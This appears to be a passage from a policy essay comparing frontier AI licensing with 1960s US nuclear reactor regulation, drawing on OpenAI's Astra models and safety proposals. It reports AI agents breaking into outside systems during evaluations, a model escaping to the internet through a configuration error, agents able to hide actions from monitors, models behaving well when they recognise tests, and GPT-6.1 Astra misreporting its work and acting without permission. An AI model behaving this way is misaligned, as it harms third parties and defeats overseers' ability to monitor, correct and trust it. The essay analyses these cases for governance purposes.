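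Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work showing that models with nearly the same loss can perform quite differently on tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study in which loss tracked ability well across changes in model size and design, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. Frontier developers rarely keep their data the same from one model to the next.

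OpenAI's own figures show that loss gives little warning of new abilities. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.) GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation text. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and models with advanced abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity have scored below 0.8. These figures are much lower than DeepMind's because loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the right token rose only from 37 percent to about 45 percent over that period.

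Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities when models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

The scaling law also covers only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pachocki accepts that this reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its loss. *Prescriptive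 Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also reports that post-training makes models with similar compute differ widely.

More compute is only one way to make a model more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, judged that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for the earlier GPT-4.5.

### What developers learn only by testing

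Once a training run is under way, developers can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. They can also extrapolate from the run's progress so far. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard fitted formula. The method requires results on the task from earlier in training, so it can't help developers decide whether to start a run.

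After training, developers look for dangerous abilities with set tasks and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour. They test separately for alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers and users intend. The two types of test have different weaknesses.

A test of a model's ability establishes only a minimum. A model that fails to break into a computer may have had a poor prompt or lacked a tool, and someone else may get more out of it later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that company policies therefore include evaluations meant to draw out a model's full capabilities. Nobody can prove that an evaluation has done so.

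Alignment tests only sample a model's behaviour, so they can miss rare failures. If a model passes all 300 tests it is given, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That rate would produce about 10,000 failures in a million tasks. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

That assumption is weakening, because models can often recognise a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real cases, but recognises 80 percent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its testers would see misbehaviour in only 2 percent of tests. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that figure, but it would still be too low. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models become more aware that someone is evaluating or training them.

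Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. If a developer waits for test results before installing strong safeguards, they may come too late to prevent harm from the test itself.

### What the rules require, and when

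Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate, since a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties | Approval before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents | None |
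| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents to the state | None |

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold in the European law but below those in the two American state laws. The heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

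The European law gives officials the earliest notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer, and none of the three laws requires government approval before training, so there is no equivalent of a reactor's construction permit.

Developers must assess risk mainly for models that are ready for use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the European and Californian laws, covers the company's released models. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model might get around human oversight.

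The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also relies on earlier models. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than an already assessed model on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would raise the risk. The developer can then skip some steps, including evaluation by outside experts. This is reasonable for a small variant of a known model. A model more capable than any before it should not qualify, because its benchmark scores will be higher. But a model with an unexpected ability could still qualify if the benchmarks don't measure that ability and nobody has discovered it yet.

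Companies' voluntary policies once tied tests more closely to scale. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's interval gives six tests and Anthropic's three. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favoured the shorter interval because learning a task from examples in the prompt, an important ability, had emerged fully over only a fivefold increase in compute.

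In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its safeguard requirements on a model's capability level. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject them under the oversight of a board committee. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule for the first time.

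### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High level.

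Before it had settled the question, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official stressed that the company had done so voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold while staff carried out smaller ones to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. The company estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covered. If the monitors flagged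 a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within thirty minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the new security requirements were in place but says little about what the smaller runs had shown. The hold was a genuine and expensive precaution, but OpenAI chose the conditions for ending it and judged for itself whether it had met them.

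The same post, published on 1 September, announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The first evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had met some of the material in training, and a perfect score can't show how far an ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI's staff therefore built a new test from twenty recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

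This is strong evidence because Astra did the dangerous thing itself, though under test conditions. However, the evidence came only after OpenAI had largely trained the model.

The evidence that Astra's safeguards worked was weaker. On a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still left about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, and Astra did in none.

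The second result is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and had trained Astra with special attention to staying within its authorised scope. A good score may show that Astra will respect limits generally, or only that it avoids that kind of failure. OpenAI added safeguards beyond alignment when it released Astra that month. It used monitors that could stop a task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

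### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also cut off internet access during training.

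METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

In the same weeks, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it had planned to release next. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to keep the pretrained model and give it further reinforcement learning.

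In this case, OpenAI's tests found the fault before the public could use the model. But less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Good results for one version were poor evidence about the next, which was worse at staying within its authorised scope, one of the things OpenAI had worked on most. A rule that excuses new models from testing because they resemble earlier ones would have to be very strict to avoid excusing this one.

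### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier RL run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as the long-term aim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use safety cases to justify building a model as well as releasing it.

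Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should clean their training tasks so that models do not earn rewards by cheating, use checkpoints from the run to attack their own security, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that they should track how often a model recognises a test and set levels at which the run must stop. The run should also pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

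Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The executives responsible for the run would be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to override a worried expert, but all the reviewers would work for the company that wants to train the model.

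A safety case for training has to make claims about a model that is not yet finished. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. Its plan eases the problem by starting at reinforcement learning, when developers can test the pretrained model and each checkpoint before going further.

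The guidelines don't apply to deployment or to pretraining, the stage at which, by Pachocki's account, surprising abilities mostly arise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a broader process, in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release.

### Proposals for limits on pretraining

Four days after that post, Pachocki proposed a limit on pretraining. Developers would agree on a level of loss and commit not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, suggests that the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

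A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute: a developer that finds a more efficient training method would reach it sooner, because the same compute would yield a lower loss. But the developer could also make a model much more capable through post-training without getting closer to the limit. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* describes other problems that Pachocki lists. Developers use different evaluation texts, so their figures are not directly comparable, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in ability, so any error in setting the limit will matter more. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

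On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and would wait longer if progress was too slow. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

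Amodei also called for laws that would change the point at which a government can intervene. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test it. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successor. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait.

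Amodei's most far-reaching proposal is to block the training, as well as the release, of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. A regulator would need evidence about a model's abilities while the developer could still stop the run. Scaling laws cannot supply that evidence, so the regulator would have to rely on tests of checkpoints saved during training. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that American lawmakers were preparing to debate AI regulation again when the new Congress met in January 2027, the month Anthropic planned to start its run.

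## What the reactor precedent implies for licensing frontier AI models

Amodei's proposal to block some training runs would bring AI regulation closer to the system Congress created for reactors in 1954, which required owners to get a permit before building. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). American law is still far from either idea. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

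### Published comparisons of nuclear and AI licensing

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern bombs, arms races and treaties. A newer group covers how governments regulate dangerous civilian industries. These writers generally want developers to show that their risks stay below a set level. They also want an outside agency to oversee a system from development to use, and a procedure for reporting accidents. Hatz describes the group as quite optimistic that existing methods of regulation can adapt to AI.

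In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues considered two licences, one for developing a model and one for releasing it widely. They noted that governments already license power generation, aviation and drug manufacturing. They thought a development licence might be necessary because someone could steal a model before its release, and because companies use models internally first and may never release some. But they would reserve licensing for the riskiest work, and they thought it could be excessive for the models that existed then.

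*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the steps in more detail, modeled mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new types of aircraft. Before training a model above a large compute threshold, a developer would need an authorization based on a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities and verified security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one, then run them once training ended. This shares one risk with the AEC's procedure, since the regulator settles the final requirements after the developer has already spent much of the money.

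*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the rules requiring accident-prevention features in reactors also suit AI. For AI, these features would include isolating a system from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying it elsewhere. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds that even test reactors need both a construction permit and an operating licence, which is a useful precedent for models that a company uses only internally.

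*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) is more critical of the nuclear record. It argues that early reactors had inherent weaknesses that engineers tried to control with added safety devices, and that disasters such as Chernobyl showed this was not enough. It concludes that developers should build human values into a model throughout training instead of adding safeguards at the end. The American record only partly supports this argument. Utilities did rely heavily on added equipment, but much of the later improvement came from better operation and upgrades to the same types of reactor.

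Other writers doubt that licensing or nuclear methods suit AI at all. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, argues that general AI poses too many kinds of risk for one licensing body, and that such a body would hold too much power over a basic technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes a related case for separate rules in each sector.

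*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) warns against borrowing safety methods designed for hardware. Pumps and valves fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, so a backup pump will usually work when the first one breaks down. Software fails because of its design, so it tends to fail again when the same conditions recur. If a monitoring program misses one dangerous action in 100, a second copy of the program will probably miss the same one. A power reactor also has one task at one site, while a general model has many uses, and Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess such a model's risks until its developer defines the conditions in which it should work.

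In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) want AI to follow more closely the nuclear precedent that engineers measure a risk and democratic institutions decide whether to accept it. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, held this view and suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use a supposed arms race with China to justify setting their own tolerance for risk.

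The AEC had no numerical limit on the chance of a severe accident when it licensed the large reactors. It asked only for "reasonable assurance". The limits that AI papers now cite came later. *Taking control* (2023) cites a limit, published in 1986, that allows a reactor to raise the cancer risk of nearby residents by no more than 0.1 percent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites another, which requires a design's expected frequency of large core melts to be below one in 10,000 years. For general-purpose AI, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) called quantitative methods of this kind "very nascent". In this respect, an AI regulator today would be closer to the AEC of 1966 than to the present NRC.

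Hatz does not mention the 1960s reactor scale-up, and nobody else seems to have published a comparison between it and AI. The comparison below depends on one country's experience with one technology.

### Where the two cases are alike

The clearest similarity is that small tests leave out what matters at full size. The semiscale model in Idaho could not show whether emergency water would cool a full-size core. AI developers can use small training runs to predict a larger model's loss well, but when a small model scores zero on a hacking test, that result does little to help them predict when a larger one will succeed.

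Both industries also make commitments early, though the parallel with reactors is weaker for models than for data centres. The AEC permitted dozens of larger plants before Oyster Creek entered commercial service. An AI developer has usually tested its previous model before it trains the next, but it may have had little experience of that previous model in use. For example, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month after GPT-6 Astra.

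Companies contract for computing much further ahead. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, says that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. It says about 80 percent of that, roughly $414 billion, cannot be cancelled, and argues that such commitments discourage any pause. The wider economy is also exposed. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* describes data-centre investment as the main source of growth in an otherwise weak American economy.

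A regulator that refused a training run might therefore face more pressure than the AEC did over any single plant. But an AI developer's investment is less tied to one project. The developer can use the same computers to serve existing models or test safeguards, whereas a utility could not turn a half-built 1,065 MWe reactor into a smaller one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite its investment.

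Prices played a larger part in the reactor market than in AI, since utilities took the turnkey offers as evidence that the technology was mature. AI customers can try a model before they depend on it, so they have better evidence that it is useful, but they still learn little about rare or severe failures. Competition rarely persuades people that AI is safe, but it gives companies and governments a reason not to wait, much as fear of Soviet and British progress did in the 1950s.

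The AEC's reviewers had far more applications than they could handle. An AI regulator would probably not have this problem, because few companies can afford to train frontier models, and *Certified Safe* counts their small number in favour of licensing. Frequent new model versions could still overload a small staff. But the regulator would be shorter of expertise than of time, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator that knows much less than the companies is more likely to end up serving their interests.

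### Where they differ

Engineers could not break the main pipe of a commercial reactor to test whether its cooling worked, but an AI developer can attack a finished, full-size model thousands of times without destroying it. This is a great advantage, and it leaves developers less excuse for ignorance. Still, test results may not predict how the model will behave in use. The model may detect that it is being tested, and Khlaaf's point about undefined uses means that no set of tests will cover everything people ask of it.

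Reactor engineers could use the laws of physics to calculate how much decay heat they had to remove, even from a reactor nobody had built. No comparable law predicts when a model will learn to attack a computer network. Reddy similarly argues that nuclear insurers could estimate risks because reactor designs were fairly stable, physical laws limited how reactors could fail, and earlier incidents provided data.

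A developer can also copy a model and change it after release. Every copy has the same faults, though the developer can correct them together if it controls the computers they run on. If someone steals the model, or the developer publishes it, nobody can recall it. Hatz notes that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. A reactor's operating licence covered one machine at one site, but an AI licence would have to cover later versions of the model and the security of its files.

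Feedback comes much faster in AI than it did in nuclear power. Utilities could not discover faults in the reactor designs of 1966 until the plants were running, well into the next decade. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of releasing the previous model. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) recommends that AI regulators learn from incidents, as nuclear regulators did after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but it also acknowledges the fear that a catastrophic loss of control over AI would leave no second chance. Quick feedback is valuable for ordinary faults, but it would not help with a failure of that kind.

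For licensing, the most important difference between reactors and AI models is when harm can begin. An unfuelled reactor cannot release radiation, so the AEC could leave questions open when it issued a construction permit. The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in the Lake Erie case. A training run has no clear point that corresponds to loading the fuel. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had decided whether to release the models involved.

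If lawmakers copied the two reactor licences exactly, the first would therefore be too lenient. There is no model to examine before training, so a regulator cannot demand proof that the finished model will be safe, but it can ask for proof that the developer can contain the model, monitor it and stop the run. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some conditions of this sort, including protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

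### Megawatts and training compute

Reactor size rose by a factor of 5.3 from plants of about 200 MWe to the 1,065 MWe units at Browns Ferry. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that training compute had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and Epoch AI has estimated about fivefold. At those rates, compute grows 5.3-fold in twelve to fifteen months. The reactor industry made its jump only once, and plant size levelled off at around 1,300 MWe, whereas fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 16,000 in seven years.

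Reactor power and training compute measure different things, although these numbers make AI developers look much more reckless than the reactor manufacturers. A core with 5.3 times the power produces 5.3 times the decay heat and, after the same time in operation, holds about 5.3 times as much radioactive material. Under DeepMind's scaling law, using 5.3 times the compute to train a larger version of its 70-billion-parameter model, with parameters and data growing equally, would lower the loss from about 1.94 to 1.88, which removes 22 percent of the loss that training can reduce. Nobody knows how to convert either the extra compute or the lower loss into an amount of danger, so the larger model might gain no dangerous ability, or it might become able to write attacks that work.

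Better algorithms and post-training can also make a model much more capable without additional compute, whereas most reactor uprates, which raised power without enlarging the core, added only a few percent. A fivefold increase in compute therefore does not mean five times the risk, and a developer that holds its compute steady may still produce a much more dangerous model.

### A temporary ceiling on scale

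The AEC set its 1973 ceiling too late to slow the jump in reactor size. An AI regulator could set a limit earlier, on training compute or, as Pachocki proposes, on loss, and raise it once there is enough evidence about the models below it.

Foreign competition is the strongest objection to a ceiling. More capable AI might give another country a military advantage or let it break into American networks, whereas larger reactors would have given it cheaper electricity and perhaps some prestige. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, so a ceiling that let a rival catch up could increase the risk.

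This is a good argument against a long national ceiling but a weaker one against a short ceiling. Anthropic has already chosen to delay its next training run by about six weeks. A longer ceiling would require agreement from other countries and a way to check that they complied. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier AI. Hatz cites work by Baker that finds verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips. But chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

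A ceiling on compute would also become less restrictive as training methods improved. If training efficiency doubled every year, for example, a model trained at the limit after three years would match one that had originally needed eight times as much compute. The regulator would have to halve the limit each year to hold ability steady. A ceiling on loss avoids this problem in pretraining but not in post-training. Governments would probably do best to reserve a ceiling for emergencies, such as when there is evidence that developers can no longer monitor their models.

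### A limit on each step

A regulator could instead allow larger models, as long as none was too much larger than the last one that developers and outsiders had tested well. The AEC had no such rule when utilities moved from 200 MWe reactors to 1,065 MWe ones. Later power uprates roughly followed such a rule in practice.

Suppose the AEC had limited each new reactor to twice the size of the largest one in service. The rule would have allowed Oyster Creek, which at 515 MWe was just under twice the size of Indian Point 1. When Oyster Creek entered service in 1969, a utility could have ordered a 1,030 MWe unit and started it in 1976, assuming seven years from order to operation. The first units above 1,000 MWe actually entered service in 1973, so the rule would have delayed them by about three years, or somewhat longer if the AEC had wanted to watch Oyster Creek run for a while first.

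A rule that limited each new model to twice the compute of the last tested one could slow AI developers much less than a similar rule would have slowed reactor builders. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months, so a developer could keep that pace if it finished testing each model within six months.

Steps are hard to measure because every available measure is a poor proxy for danger. A limit on compute would probably not have applied to GPT-5, which seems to have needed less compute than GPT-4.5, and it might not have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra either. A developer could also split a large advance in ability into several steps that each looked small.

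The best reply is to use compute only to trigger tests, and to limit how far a training run may depart from its forecast. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints to see how predictable its progress is. For example, a developer might forecast that a quarter of the way through training, its model would solve 20 to 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If the model solved 55 percent, the run would stop until the developer could explain why. The semiscale tests were useful to the AEC in much the same way, because they showed that its forecasts were wrong even though the test apparatus was too crude to imitate a power plant.

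A developer could make its forecasts very broad so that they are unlikely to be wrong. The regulator would have to respond to a broad forecast by requiring a smaller step. This rule would still miss abilities that nobody thought to test, but it makes a limit on the size of each step more useful than a fixed ceiling.

### An independent committee of experts

The ACRS, which found the flaw in the AEC's reliance on containment, is the best reactor precedent for outside review. It also shows how independence can fail, because the AEC's commissioners persuaded it to hold back its letter and gave the problem to a task force drawn partly from the industry. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes a political and regulatory environment favourable to the nuclear industry in the years after 1954.

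An AI committee would therefore need access to models during training, money for its own tests, and the right to publish its advice without permission. Its members should not work for the companies they review, and it should not answer to an agency whose job is to promote AI.

Those conditions make it harder to find qualified reviewers. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) warns that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none, and that AI companies will be reluctant to lend key employees. Its writer sits on an advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the article recommends peer review like the institute's, in which experts from each nuclear company inspect the others' plants. This spreads knowledge without leaving all the reviewing to outsiders.

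But nuclear peer review worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. The article says that fear of heavier regulation motivates companies to police themselves, and that the American government may have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and place independent examiners inside the companies.

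The shortage of experts is a serious obstacle but probably not a decisive one. The ACRS managed with a small panel, and there are few frontier developers to review. The *Los Angeles Times* article argues that enough top engineers worry about AI to staff a well-paid system. A committee that gives public advice and leaves the final decision to a government agency would also have less power than the single licensing body Ball fears. This rule would probably be the easiest of the four to introduce, and the others depend on it because someone has to judge when a model is well tested or a safety question is settled.

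### Safety research before approval

If the AEC had waited for the LOFT reactor to test emergency cooling before it issued permits for large plants, it would have delayed those plants by more than a decade, and the test results would have been mainly reassuring.

Delay is therefore the strongest objection to this rule, and it still influences policy. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a Washington research group, the federal government has ordered a sweeping revision of the NRC's licensing procedures, partly to make them faster. For AI, the delay might be indefinite, because nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*. A strict rule would then amount to a ban. *Taking control* proposes something close to a ban on models above a compute threshold when their developers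 lack positive evidence of safety.

Some research may also need the larger model. *Book Review*, a discussion of a history of nuclear risk assessment, notes that reactor performance improved through experience and maturing technology as well as regulation. A rule against building anything new would keep developers from learning this way.

However, the LOFT results could have come sooner. If permits had depended on them, the AEC and the manufacturers would both have had a reason to spend more on the tests. AI companies have more money than the AEC's researchers did, and many of their experiments take weeks instead of years.

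A narrower version of the rule would set a few questions before training starts and require answers before the model moves to its next use. One might be whether monitors can catch a model that is trying to hide its actions. If the evidence was incomplete, the regulator could approve limited use, much as the ACRS recommended holding Zion to 85 percent of full power. For AI, that might mean restricting the model to a small group of users or banning its use in developing its successor.

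Some delay may also set the industry back less than an accident would. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. The accident cannot explain all of the nuclear industry's decline, which had begun several years earlier in the United States. But it did lasting damage to public support, and a serious AI accident could do the same.

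Limited approval works only if the developer cannot lift the limit on its own. The ACRS kept its limit at Zion despite the threat of a power shortage, whereas OpenAI itself decided when to end its August 2026 training hold.
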